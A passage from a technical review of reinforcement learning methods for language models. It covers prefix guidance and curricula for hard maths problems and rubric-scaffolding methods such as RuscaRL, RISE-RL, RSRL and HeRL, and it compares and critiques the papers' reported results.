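Most of the gain comes from adjusting the prefix length. With fixed lengths, the model eventually solves many of the prefixed problems every time, while some others remain unsolved, and neither kind then contributes to training. Fixed lengths followed by a gradual withdrawal gave 38.7 per cent on the held-out problems. Adjusting a single length for all problems gave 45.3 per cent, and adding the offsets for difficulty gave the full method's 48.2 per cent.

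The exact target matters less. Targets between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent gave similar results, as expected from the broad peak in the chance of a mixed group. However, a target of 12.5 per cent lowered accuracy on the held-out problems to 41.9.

Prefixed responses are shorter, so the adaptive method also made about two passes through the training problems while GRPO made one. This doesn't explain the difference, because GRPO remained far behind when it ran for the same number of steps, which took about twice the computation. The gain over GRPO was smaller for larger models: 22 percentage points with 0.6 billion parameters, 18 with 1.7 billion and 9 with 4 billion.

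### Does the gain survive without the prefix?

The held-out results show that training with prefixes carries over to solving problems without them, at least in mathematics. Even when Beliaev never withdrew the prefixes during training, the model solved 44.8 per cent of the held-out problems unaided. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 56.3 per cent after the full method, compared with 35.1 per cent after GRPO and 32.8 per cent before training, so the method did more than make existing solutions more reliable.

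The model also solved about 17 per cent of the training problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts before training. This is weaker evidence, because the model could already solve some of these problems occasionally. A problem with a 5 per cent success rate has a 44 per cent chance of producing 16 failures in a row. The prefixes also gave the model parts of the solutions, although the update excluded those tokens.

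Qu and colleagues found a smaller gain with fixed prefixes. On their hard training problems, the model trained with prefixes solved about 10 percentage points more unaided within 16 attempts than with standard training. On new competition problems, single-attempt accuracy rose from 48 to as much as 58 per cent, and the share solved within 16 attempts rose from 77 to 83 per cent. They suggest that the skill transfers to unaided attempts because reasoning models often reconsider earlier steps. A model working from a prefix may therefore also practise parts of the solution that the prefix covers.

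### Curricula for hard problems

Qu and colleagues tested whether easier problems prepare a model for hard ones by mixing 256 hard problems with 256 that the model already solved about 30 per cent of the time. Progress on the hard problems was faster at first but levelled off sooner, and the model ended up solving fewer of them than when it trained on the hard ones alone. Mixing in still easier problems made this worse. Qu and colleagues attribute the result to interference, in which problems with some successes produce larger updates that can move the shared parameters in directions that don't help with the other problems.

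In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, the easy problem did less harm when it was closely related to the hard one than when it was unrelated. This may explain why Prakash and Buvanesh had more success with easier problems, since theirs were smaller versions of the same path-finding task.

Cai and colleagues select suitably difficult problems and use a few complete solutions from a teacher model. In each round, they sample up to 256 responses per problem, record how many it takes to get the first correct one, averaged over three runs, and then sort the problems into five levels.

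| Level | First success |
|---|---|
| Easy | Attempt 1 |
| Medium | Attempts 2–8 |
| Hard | Attempts 9–32 |
| Frontier | Attempts 33–256 |
| Beyond | None in 256 |

The teacher writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems from the top two levels, and the model learns to imitate them in a brief phase of supervised training. The model then trains with ordinary GRPO on a range of levels that includes hard problems and enough solvable ones to provide rewards. Afterward, the program measures the difficulty of every problem again and starts the next round, for three rounds in all.

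Cai and colleagues compared this curriculum with ordinary reinforcement learning for five models on three maths benchmarks. The average share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points under the curriculum and fell by 0.5 under ordinary training. Before training, there were 538 cases in which a model failed a test problem on all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases where they had previously succeeded. If these changes were due to chance alone, the numbers of gains and losses would be similar.

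The results varied by model. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning worked better than the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks, and single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 was 46.2 per cent, compared with 34.4 under the curriculum. Some starting scores are suspiciously low. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning started at only 15.2 per cent on MATH500, which suggests that many of its answers were incomplete or in the wrong format. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish and format answers properly.

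For two of the three models with detailed records, nearly all of the reduction in unsolved training problems came in the first round. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 113 unsolved problems to 41 in that round, and had 45 after the third. Ordinary training had neither the teacher's solutions nor the changing difficulty, so the comparison with it doesn't separate their effects.

### From maths problems to rubrics

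Prefixes are harder to use with rubrics. In a maths solution, later steps depend on earlier ones, so a good beginning makes the right ending more likely, but many rubric criteria are nearly independent of one another. If a prefix for the question about the premature infant already described the likely X-ray findings, every response would meet that criterion, and its term in the advantage would again be zero. If the prefix stopped before the description, the model could explain well why to choose an X-ray and still never mention what it might show.

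## Showing the model the criteria during training

When training uses a rubric, the training program can add the missing criteria to the prompt. In *RuACT*'s test, stating a criterion raised the rate at which Qwen3-4B met it from about 1 per cent to 91 per cent. But the model must eventually meet the criteria without seeing them, because users don't attach rubrics to their questions. Several methods therefore have the model write responses with criteria in the prompt, then try to teach it to write similar ones without them.

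### Different amounts of help within a group

Zhou and colleagues proposed RuscaRL (rubric-scaffolded reinforcement learning) in August 2025 and revised it in January 2026. The name comes from educational psychology, where scaffolding means helping pupils with tasks just beyond their ability and withdrawing the help as they improve. In RuscaRL, the prompt lists some of the criteria as points to include or avoid, and tells the model not to mention them in its answer. The judge grades every response on the full rubric.

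Responses in the same group see different shares of the rubric. In a group of $G$, response $i$ sees the share

$$\lambda_i(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(t-t_0)}}\cdot\frac{G-i}{G-1}$$

where $t$ is the fraction of training completed. The second factor falls in equal steps from 1 for the first response to 0 for the last. The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near 1 for a while and then drops to 0. For most models, Zhou and colleagues set its midpoint $t_0$ at 0.2 and its steepness $\alpha$ at 125. The program multiplies each share by the number of criteria, rounds the result and picks that many criteria at random.

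The table shows how many criteria each of eight responses sees when the rubric has ten.

| Training completed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 18% | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 22% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 23% onwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main medical run made five passes through 4,500 prompts in batches of 64, or about 350 steps. The fading therefore took only about 20 steps, around step 70, and the model spent the last three-quarters of training without seeing the criteria.

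The uneven shares suit GRPO because it compares responses within a group. Suppose the model meets a criterion 1 per cent of the time unaided and 90 per cent of the time when the prompt states it. With eight unguided responses, the criterion affects the update in about 8 per cent of groups. With the shares in the table's first row, more than 99 per cent of groups include some responses that meet the criterion and some that miss it. Showing the full rubric to all eight would work less well, because in 43 per cent of groups every response would meet the criterion and it would again have no effect on the update.

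### Training as if there had been no help

GRPO's update uses the ratio of each token's new and old probabilities, and for a guided response the program has to decide which prompt to use when it computes them. RuscaRL uses the original question, without any criteria, in both:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The update makes a good guided response more likely as an answer to the plain question. If the criteria stayed in both prompts, training would mostly teach the model to follow criteria given in its prompt, which it already does well.

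In theory, the denominator should be computed with the criteria in the prompt, because the old policy had them in its prompt when it generated the response. This correction, called importance sampling, reweights samples from one distribution so that they can be used in place of samples from another. But it would nearly cancel the effect of showing the criteria. Suppose the first word of the missing X-ray description has a probability of 50 per cent with the criteria and 1 per cent without them. The corrected ratio would start at 0.02, whereas RuscaRL's starts at 1, so the correction would initially reduce the reward's effect on that word to a fiftieth.

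Zhou and colleagues tested all three versions on HealthBench-500, a set of 500 HealthBench prompts kept out of training. The trained model scored 56.4 with the criteria in neither probability, 44.8 with them only in the denominator, and 45.7 with them in both. Training without any help gave 52.0, so the help improved the score only when the criteria were in neither probability.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the corrected version's low score to its high variance. RuscaRL avoids this problem because it omits the correction. However, its guided updates therefore don't estimate the gradient of the average reward for unguided responses, so there is no theoretical guarantee that they raise that average.

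### What RuscaRL gained

The main results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the table, "full rubric always shown" means that every prompt contained all the criteria throughout training, as in an earlier method called MeRF. LLMEval-Med is a separate set of clinical questions.

| Training | HealthBench-500 | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 48.0 |
| Plain rubric training | 52.0 | 56.5 |
| Full rubric always shown | 36.8 | 56.1 |
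| RuscaRL | 56.4 | 65.3 |

Using the rubric as a reward produced most of the improvement on HealthBench, and RuscaRL added another 4.4 points. Always showing the model the full rubric worked much worse than never showing it, presumably because the model came to depend on it.

RuscaRL's advantage over plain rubric training shrank when the model first learned to imitate answers that GPT-4.1 had written with the help of the criteria. Plain rubric training then reached 55.5 and RuscaRL 56.9. For the base version of the same model, which had no instruction training, RuscaRL scored slightly lower than plain training after imitation (35.4 against 36.5). Imitation and scaffolding both expose the model to responses it would rarely write, so each partly substitutes for the other.

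RuscaRL still outscored plain training when Zhou and colleagues damaged the rubrics. When they deleted half the criteria at random, RuscaRL scored 48.1 and plain training 43.2. However, changing the judge affected scores more than the scaffolding did. Replacing the training judge, Qwen3-32B, with a faster model from the same family lowered RuscaRL's score from 56.4 to 48.9.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether RuscaRL only makes existing good answers more common. If so, the original model should catch up given enough attempts, as happened in Yue and colleagues' maths tests. Zhou's team sampled up to 2,048 responses per prompt and kept the best one. RuscaRL's best responses still scored higher than those of the original model or the model with plain rubric training.

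Qwen3-32B, chosen to save money, scored these responses and had also supplied the training rewards. The highest-scoring of 2,048 candidates may have won because the judge overrated it, and training had given the model many opportunities to learn which errors that judge makes. The result would be more convincing with a different judge.

Another measurement compares how likely the trained and original models are to write the trained model's responses. For the median response, the likelihood per token rose by a factor of 2.19 after RuscaRL and 1.46 after plain training. Over 100 tokens, these factors compound to about 10<sup>34</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup>. The original model would practically never have written either set of responses word for word, so this measure can't distinguish new content from new wording.

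### Testing the schedule

Zhou and colleagues compared the graded shares with simpler arrangements in which the model was given the full rubric for none, four or all eight of the responses. The graded shares worked best, which fits the arithmetic above.

Zhou and colleagues also tried keeping the help constant, reducing it linearly, and reducing it along various power curves. The sigmoid schedule gave the best score. With a linear decline and ten criteria, the response shown the most criteria would still see at least one until training was about 95 per cent complete. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such long exposure makes the model rely on the criteria instead of the question.

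Setting the midpoint of the fade too early left the model without enough help, and setting it too late made the model dependent on it. Fading the help too abruptly made training unstable. RuscaRL still beat plain rubric training at all but the most extreme settings. The best midpoint appears to depend on the model, since Zhou and colleagues used 0.1 for models with 30 billion parameters and 0.3 for the smallest Llama. They seem to have compared these settings on HealthBench, the source of the headline result, so the reported advantage may be slightly too large.

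### Showing only the criteria that the model misses

*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues against putting guided and unguided responses in the same group. Suppose four guided responses score 0.8 each, and four unguided ones score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The group's mean is 0.625, so even the best unguided response has a negative advantage, and training discourages it. In a group of only unguided responses, the two best would have positive advantages.

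RISE-RL separates the two kinds. For each prompt, the program samples eight unguided responses and uses them for ordinary GRPO. It then ranks the criteria by priority, which is each criterion's weight times the number of responses that failed it. In the four-response example from *CriPO*, the priorities are 6 for C2, 4 for C4, 3 for C1 and 2 for C3, so the unexplored criterion, C4, ranks second despite its small weight.

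The program adds the highest-ranked criteria, at most five, to the prompt as points that deserve attention, then samples eight guided responses. The judge grades these on the full rubric, and the program keeps only those that score above the unguided average, which is 4.25 points in the example. A guided response that met C1, C2 and C4 would score 7, so the program would keep it. One that met only C2 and C4 would score 4, and the program would discard it even though no unguided response had met C4.

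Next, the program removes the criteria and trains the model to give the remaining responses as answers to the original question. Responses that beat the average by more get more weight. Within a response, the loss for a token with unguided probability $p$ is

$$-\log\frac{p}{p+\gamma}$$

with $\gamma = 0.1$. Its gradient is $\gamma/(p+\gamma)$ times the gradient for ordinary imitation. A token with a probability of 1 per cent therefore gets 91 per cent of the usual push, while one with a probability of 90 per cent gets only 10 per cent. The model learns most from the words it would hardly have written without help.

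This loss is added to the GRPO loss with a small coefficient, 0.05 for writing and chat and 0.01 for health and science. As the model learns, the gap between guided and unguided rewards narrows. Hou and colleagues switch the guidance off when the gap levels out, which happened at step 80 in writing and step 60 in health for Qwen3-14B.

They trained separate models for writing, chat, health and science on prompts from RubricHub, a large collection of questions with rubrics. The averages below cover eight benchmarks, and none of the test prompts contained criteria.

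| | Untrained | Plain rubric training | RuscaRL | RISE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average | 47.2 | 56.2 | 48.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, average | 57.1 | 67.2 | 58.9 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, creative writing | 64.9 | 64.9 | 42.8 | 71.0 |

RISE-RL samples and grades twice as many responses as plain training while the guidance lasts. On two writing benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 59.4 with RISE-RL and 57.1 with plain training for the same number of steps. When plain training ran for about the same amount of time as RISE-RL, its average rose to 58.2, so extra computation explains about half of the gain in this comparison.

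On one health question, all eight responses at the start of training failed a criterion that asked for a disclaimer about medical advice and a recommendation to consult an obstetrician before travel. By step 300, every response from RISE-RL met it, while five of eight from plain training still failed. Plain training also taught the behaviour, perhaps by carrying it over from other prompts, but more slowly.

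Hou and colleagues checked which parts of the method matter by changing one at a time, using Qwen3-4B and two science benchmarks.

| Version | ResearchQA | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rubric training | 74.5 | 47.7 | 61.1 |
| RISE-RL | 77.1 | 49.1 | 63.1 |
| Five criteria chosen at random | 76.1 | 42.9 | 59.5 |
| Five criteria with the largest weights | 76.0 | 45.0 | 60.5 |
| No filter on guided responses | 75.9 | 45.0 | 60.4 |

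All three simplified versions scored lower on average than plain training. But the losses come entirely from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions on which repeated tests of the same model varied by as much as 3 points. On ResearchQA, where models write long answers that a judge grades with rubrics, every form of guidance beat plain training. So the evidence that guidance helps on rubric-graded answers is stronger than the evidence for this way of choosing criteria.

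On writing tasks, showing the model five of the criteria it had missed worked better than showing it one, ten or all of them. A single criterion may reflect a mistake by the judge, and a long list can distract the model from the question.

The timing of the switch-off had a modest effect. The table gives Qwen3-14B's average on three health benchmarks.

| Guidance ends at step | Average |
|---|---|
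| 0 (plain rubric training) | 70.9 |
| 20 | 72.0 |
| 40 | 72.4 |
| 60 | 73.1 |
| 100 | 72.0 |
| Never | 71.1 |

When guidance continued throughout training, the HealthBench score was 56.0, lower than the 57.9 from plain training. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that help should end early, even though RISE-RL keeps guided responses out of the GRPO group. A simpler rule, which ends guidance once the training reward has risen by 0.1, worked about as well on writing as choosing the end point by hand, and slightly better on science.

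### Guidance based on weaknesses shared across prompts

RuscaRL and RISE-RL withdraw help from every prompt at about the same time. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes RSRL, which decides before each update whether a given prompt needs help. It combines the model's results on that prompt with the model's record on similar criteria elsewhere.

Before training, a language model sorts the criteria for 2,460 science questions into groups and, where possible, matches each group to one of six general abilities, such as quantitative derivation, explaining mechanisms and assessing evidence. Before each update, the policy writes four unguided responses to every question in the batch. For each question, the program averages the responses' scores on each ability, then combines that average with a running average for the same ability across questions. With four responses,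 the question's average counts for one-third and the running average for two-thirds.

The program compares the combined score $S$ with a target of 0.75 and calculates a deficit:

$$h = \max\left(0,\ \frac{0.75 - S}{0.75}\right)$$

If the local score is 0.3 and the running average is 0.6, $S$ is 0.5 and the deficit is one-third. The ability with the largest deficit becomes the target. Guidance begins only if the deficit exceeds 0.05 and the model rarely succeeds, meaning that the four responses score zero on every relevant criterion or that at most a quarter of their scores count as positive. If both conditions hold, the program then samples four guided and four unguided responses. Otherwise, all eight are unguided.

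Averaging results on similar criteria across questions makes better use of sparse evidence. Four failures on one question could be bad luck, but a low average across hundreds of questions is unlikely to be. The averages can also show that a model no longer needs help with one ability but still needs it with another.

The guidance changes the model's probabilities only slightly. At each token, the program compares the model's probabilities when the prompt describes the target ability with its probabilities when the prompt contains neutral advice. It then shifts the unguided probabilities towards the tokens that the description makes more likely. Huang and colleagues limit the shift so that it cannot multiply any token's probability by more than about 1.16. If the first word of a missing description has a probability of 1 per cent, the guidance can therefore raise it to about 1.16 per cent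 at most.

Unlike RuscaRL, RSRL applies an importance-sampling correction. It weights each response by

$$\frac{P_0(y)}{\tfrac12 P_0(y)+\tfrac12 Q(y)}$$

where $P_0$ and $Q$ are the response's probabilities without and with guidance. If guidance made a response 99 times as likely, its weight would be only 0.02. Strong guidance would therefore find new behaviour but teach the model little of it, while weak guidance finds little new behaviour in the first place.

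Huang and colleagues' measurements confirm that the guidance is weak. On 900 questions that triggered it, guided responses averaged only 0.0017 higher on the target ability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Quadrupling the guidance's strength raised the difference to 0.013, but this increase could be due to chance.

After 100 updates, RSRL beat plain rubric training by 2.6 points on ResearchQA, 1.8 and 2.4 points on two other science benchmarks, and 0.1 points on held-out RubricHub questions. Guidance probably did not produce these gains. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the average score on 128 development questions fell from 55.4 to 48.4, about 6 points below plain rubric training. But guidance had almost no measurable effect on the responses, so removing it is unlikely to have caused a 7-point drop, and variation between training runs may account for much of the difference. RSRL also changes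 how criteria contribute to the advantages, and removing that change lowered the score by almost as much.

### The drop when the help ends

Hou and colleagues' RuscaRL runs phased out the criteria shown to the model around step 100 of 500. In the two runs they plotted, Qwen3-4B in writing and Qwen3-14B in chat, the average training reward fell sharply at that point. It then rose gradually but never returned to its earlier level.

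Part of this drop is unavoidable. Before step 100, the average includes responses written with up to the full rubric in view. If those responses average 0.8 and unguided ones average 0.5, removing the rubric lowers the reward even if the policy doesn't change. A final reward below the earlier level shows only that the trained model does less well alone than the early model did with help. Finding out whether the help did any damage would require tracking the unguided responses separately through the transition.

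The benchmark results are mixed. In chat, where the reward collapsed, Qwen3-14B's score still rose from 21.1 to 46.0, not far behind the 49.9 it reached with plain training. In writing, Qwen3-4B gained almost nothing. The clearest sign of harm is Qwen3-14B's creative writing score, which RuscaRL lowered from 64.9 to 42.8.

Hou and colleagues suggest that a long list of criteria distracts the model from the user's question and leads to responses very unlike its natural ones. Xia and colleagues call the general problem a training-inference mismatch. In a guided response, the criteria help shape the opening, and the model chooses each later token based on that opening. When it answers without the criteria after training, it writes its own opening, and the rest of what it learned may no longer fit.

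Suppose guided responses announce early on that they will cover the likely X-ray findings, and training teaches the model to follow this announcement with a good description. If the unguided model makes the announcement only 3 per cent of the time, the new skill will rarely appear. Computing probabilities without the criteria in the prompt, as RuscaRL does, makes the announcement itself more likely, but it can't give the model practice in continuing from its own openings. The unguided training that follows in both RuscaRL and RISE-RL does provide this practice. (CriPO avoids the mismatch by training on responses that the model wrote without help.)

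### Why the results for RuscaRL conflict

Five research teams have compared RuscaRL with plain rubric training. The table gives Zhou and colleagues' scores on HealthBench-500 and the other teams' averages over several benchmarks. The benchmarks differ, so only scores in the same row can be compared.

| Study | Model | Training judge | Plain | RuscaRL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-32B | 52.0 | 56.4 | +4.4 |
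| Xia and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | 71.2 | +2.1 |
| Xia and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | 61.2 | 62.6 | +1.4 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-4B | Doubao-mini | 45.6 | 45.2 | −0.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-120b | 63.4 | 61.4 | −2.0 |
| Hou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-120b | 56.2 | 48.2 | −8.0 |
| Hou and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-120b | 67.2 | 58.9 | −8.3 |

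The choice of model can't explain the conflict, because four of the teams trained the same model, Qwen3-4B, and still got different results. All four tested it on ResearchQA, where RuscaRL scored 2.4 higher than plain training for Xia and colleagues, but 0.1 lower for Huang and colleagues, 1.6 lower in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and 8.2 lower for Hou and colleagues.

Xia and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* both trained their science models on RaR-Science, yet their results on ResearchQA point in opposite directions, so the training prompts alone don't explain the difference either. Xia and colleagues trained for 400 steps with Qwen3-32B as the judge and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the tests, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained for 300 steps with Doubao-mini as the judge and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge the tests.

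RuscaRL did better than plain training only where Qwen3-32B was the training judge. The choice of judge could matter, because one that gives credit for any mention of a listed point would give guided responses a larger advantage. But the three teams with less favourable results also took all or most of their prompts from RubricHub, so the table can't separate the judge's effect from that of the data.

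Another problem with Hou and colleagues' comparison is that the two methods used different settings. Plain training had no KL penalty, a looser upper clipping limit of 28 per cent and a deduction for overlong responses. For RuscaRL, they followed Zhou and colleagues' published recipe, which had a KL penalty of 0.001 and limited the model at each step to at most 20 tokens, drawn only from the most likely ones that together made up 80 per cent of the probability. Hou and colleagues report no such restriction for plain training.

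Restricted sampling makes missing behaviour much harder to find. If the first word of a missing passage has a probability of 1 per cent, the restriction will usually exclude that word, and no number of unguided samples will then contain the passage. Zhou and colleagues used these settings for most of their models but dropped them for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose entropy collapsed. In Hou and colleagues' runs, the restriction applied for the roughly 400 steps after the scaffolding had ended. The 8-point gap is therefore the difference between two whole training recipes, and the scaffolding may account for only part of it.

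A more controlled experiment does support Hou and colleagues' objection to mixed groups. They built a version of RISE-RL that chose criteria and generated guided responses in the same way, but put the guided responses into the GRPO group. It scored lower than the normal version on all four writing and health benchmarks. This suggests that separate groups are better, but it doesn't show that mixed groups are worse than no guidance.

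*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has the best-matched comparison of the five. It used the same optimiser settings for both methods, tested four subject areas, and repeated each training run with three random seeds. Hou and colleagues also report three results for each score, but they tested one trained model three times, so their results don't show how much the outcome would vary if training were repeated. The most reasonable estimate from this evidence is that RuscaRL makes little difference to Qwen3-4B on average, but can help or hurt depending on the setup.

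A fair test would compare training with and without scaffolding under Xia and colleagues' settings, and again under Hou and colleagues', with several seeds for each combination. If RuscaRL helped under one set of settings and hurt under the other, researchers could swap the judge, the data, the KL penalty and the sampling limits one at a time to find the cause. Both methods would need equal tuning on prompts kept separate from the final test. This includes tuning when the help ends, which Zhou and colleagues adjusted for each model, while Hou and colleagues fixed it at 20 per cent of training, as did Huang and colleagues. Researchers should also record unguided scores just before and after the help ends, and count how many of the initially unexplored criteria the model later meets on its own.

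## Revising the best failed response

HeRL (hindsight experience guided reinforcement learning), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Experience is the Best Teacher*, has the model revise a response it has already written, so the feedback can be specific to that draft. In RuscaRL and RISE-RL, the model writes each guided response from scratch.

### One training step

For each prompt, the model first writes seven responses without help, and the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. The program takes the highest-scoring response that still fails a criterion and builds a second prompt containing the original question, the response, the criteria it meets, those it misses, and instructions to fix the misses with as few edits as possible. The judge grades the revision on the full rubric, and the revision joins the seven originals as the eighth member of the group. If several responses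 tie for the highest score, the model revises each one and the program keeps the best revision.

In one example, the question is how house and electronic dance music use piano chords, and the answer must follow seven rules. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's draft followed six but had only about 114 words instead of the required 150 to 200. The revision kept every sentence and inserted two more, which brought it to about 152 words and raised the score from 0.857 to 1.

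The program also changes the reward of each draft it selected. If the draft scored $r$ and its revision scored $\tilde r$, the draft's reward becomes

$$r + 0.05\,(\tilde r - r)$$

This favours drafts that are easy to improve. But the model can't gain by leaving out an easy criterion, because it would lose the criterion's full weight and get back at most a twentieth of it.

### What one revision does to the group

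In the four-response example, C1 and C2 are worth three points each, C3 and C4 are worth one each, and no response meets C4. Response 1 has the highest score, so the model revises it. Suppose the revision meets all four criteria.

| Response | Criteria met | Old reward | Old advantage | New reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1, C2 | 6 | +1.61 | 6.1 | +0.60 |
| 2 | C1, C3 | 4 | −0.23 | 4 | −0.57 |
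| 3 | C2, C3 | 4 | −0.23 | 4 | −0.57 |
| 4 | C1 | 3 | −1.15 | 3 | −1.12 |
| Revision | All | – | – | 8 | +1.66 |

One response in five now meets C4, so the criterion raises the revision's score relative to the mean by 0.8 points and lowers every other response's by 0.2. The advantages of the responses that meet C3 used to add up to −0.46 and now add up to +0.52, so training no longer suppresses C3. The drawback, which Hou and colleagues raised about mixed groups, is that training encourages the best unguided response much less than before.

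Revision has the largest effect when the group provides no signal. If seven responses all meet C1, C2 and C3 but miss C4, every advantage is zero. All seven tie for best, so the model revises each of them. If three revisions succeed, one of them joins the group and gets an advantage of +2.64. The three drafts that led to successful revisions get −0.29, and the other four get −0.44.

A revision that meets C4 but no longer meets C2 scores 4 points and gets an advantage of −0.19, so training discourages the only response that meets C4. *Seq@K* (2026), which tests how models use feedback over successive attempts, found that revisions sometimes break criteria that the previous attempt had met, especially on tests such as AdvancedIF that require several criteria at once. Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised programs were identical to the previous attempt 48 per cent of the time. Unlike RISE-RL, HeRL has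 no filter in its equations to discard low-scoring revisions.

### Learning from failure in hindsight

The "hindsight" in the name comes from robotics. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their program stores each failed attempt a second time, replacing the original goal with what the attempt achieved, and learns from this copy as a success.

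"Hindsight Experience Replay" tested hindsight replay on a puzzle in which the program flips the bits of a string, one at a time, until the string matches a target. The program gets no partial credit. A standard algorithm could solve strings of up to 13 bits. With hindsight replay, the same algorithm solved strings of up to 50 bits.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) brought the idea to language models with a method called HiR, described in *Replay Failures as Successes*. Several of them later worked on HeRL. If a response follows five of an instruction's seven constraints, HiR deletes the other two from the instruction and counts the response as a success. The same response still counts as a failure under the original instruction, so the model learns to tell the two instructions apart.

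Deleting constraints from the prompt, as HiR does, helps when the reward is all-or-nothing, because it creates successes in groups that had none. But it can't teach the model to follow the deleted constraints. It also works only when the criteria are in the prompt. The question about the premature infant doesn't include a request to describe the X-ray findings, so HiR would have nothing to delete. HeRL instead keeps the goal and changes the response, so it can supply behaviour that was missing from the group.

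### Results on three models

Zhang and colleagues compared HeRL with plain rubric training on instruction-following and medical prompts, using eight responses per prompt. The table gives the scores for plain training, followed by those for HeRL.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 → 82.4 | 79.1 → 82.4 | 85.8 → 86.1 |
| IFBench | 31.6 → 39.7 | 26.6 → 30.6 | 36.9 → 39.7 |
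| MulDimIF | 73.5 → 83.4 | 77.6 → 84.7 | 79.0 → 82.5 |
| WritingBench | 54.8 → 59.1 | 39.7 → 45.4 | 83.9 → 85.7 |
| LLMEval-Med | 60.5 → 65.0 | 18.5 → 18.7 | 78.1 → 79.3 |
| HealthBench-500 | 30.5 → 34.3 | 17.8 → 26.6 | 41.7 → 43.6 |

HeRL did better in all 18 comparisons. The average gain was 6.0 points for Qwen2.5, 4.9 for Llama and 1.9 for Qwen3, the strongest of the three before training. The first three tests measure instruction-following. WritingBench measures writing, which was not among the training tasks.

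The instruction-following comparison may be less direct than it looks. All nine of its plain-training scores match to the decimal those of a baseline in *Replay Failures as Successes*, which came out three months earlier, so the HeRL team probably reused them. The earlier paper used DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge and HeRL used GPT-4o mini, so some of the gain could come from the change of judge. On the writing and medical tests, GPT-4o mini supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, which could favour a method that learns more from that judge.

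An outside test found smaller gains. Xia and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with HeRL, using one judge for training and another for testing. The 1.7B model averaged 63.0 with HeRL and 61.2 with GRPO, and the 4B model averaged 70.7 and 69.1, which put HeRL about level with RuscaRL. Almost all of the gain over GRPO was in medicine, where HeRL added 2.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger. In science, each model gained on one benchmark and lost on the other. On RaR-Science, the 4B model scored 74.5 with HeRL and 76.0 with GRPO. These results come from single training runs, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.

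Training with HeRL also took longer, averaging 29.7 hours compared with 17.4 for GRPO, because each prompt goes through two rounds of writing and two rounds of judging. For the 1.7B model in medicine, however, HeRL reached GRPO's final score after only 2.5 hours.

### The feedback stays in the prompt

When HeRL trains on a revision, it keeps the draft and the feedback, here written $h$, in the prompt for both of the probabilities in GRPO's ratio:

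$$\tilde\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t\mid x,\,h,\,\tilde y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tilde y_t\mid x,\,h,\,\tilde y_{<t})}$$

The update therefore makes the revision more likely when the model is given the question, the draft and the list of missed criteria. This trains the model to revise well. A user's question comes without a draft or a list, so the model's answers to users improve only if the practice in revising carries over.

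The model also learns mostly from the new words. When the draft is in the prompt, the tokens in a copied sentence are already nearly certain, and rewarding a token with a probability of 99 per cent barely changes its logit. In the piano example, the model would mainly learn to write the two inserted sentences when told that the answer is too short.

HeRL passes the ratio through a further function, $f(\tilde\rho)=\tilde\rho/(\tilde\rho+1)$, which is meant to strengthen learning from unlikely tokens. As the equations stand, it doesn't do this at the first update on a batch, because the ratio is then 1 for every token, however unlikely. The function therefore cuts every token's contribution to the gradient to a quarter of its usual size.

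Zhang and colleagues tested the alternative of removing the feedback and training on the revision as if it were a direct response to the original question.

| Model and test | Plain training | Feedback removed | Feedback kept | Feedback kept, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, IFBench | 31.6 | 32.3 | 36.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5, WritingBench | 54.8 | 52.7 | 58.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5, HealthBench-500 | 30.5 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 34.3 |
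| Llama, IFBench | 26.6 | 28.3 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| Llama, WritingBench | 39.7 | 33.7 | 41.1 | 45.4 |
| Llama, HealthBench-500 | 17.8 | 23.9 | 23.5 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3, IFBench | 36.9 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3, WritingBench | 83.9 | 66.2 | 85.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3, HealthBench-500 | 41.7 | 40.9 | 43.8 | 43.6 |

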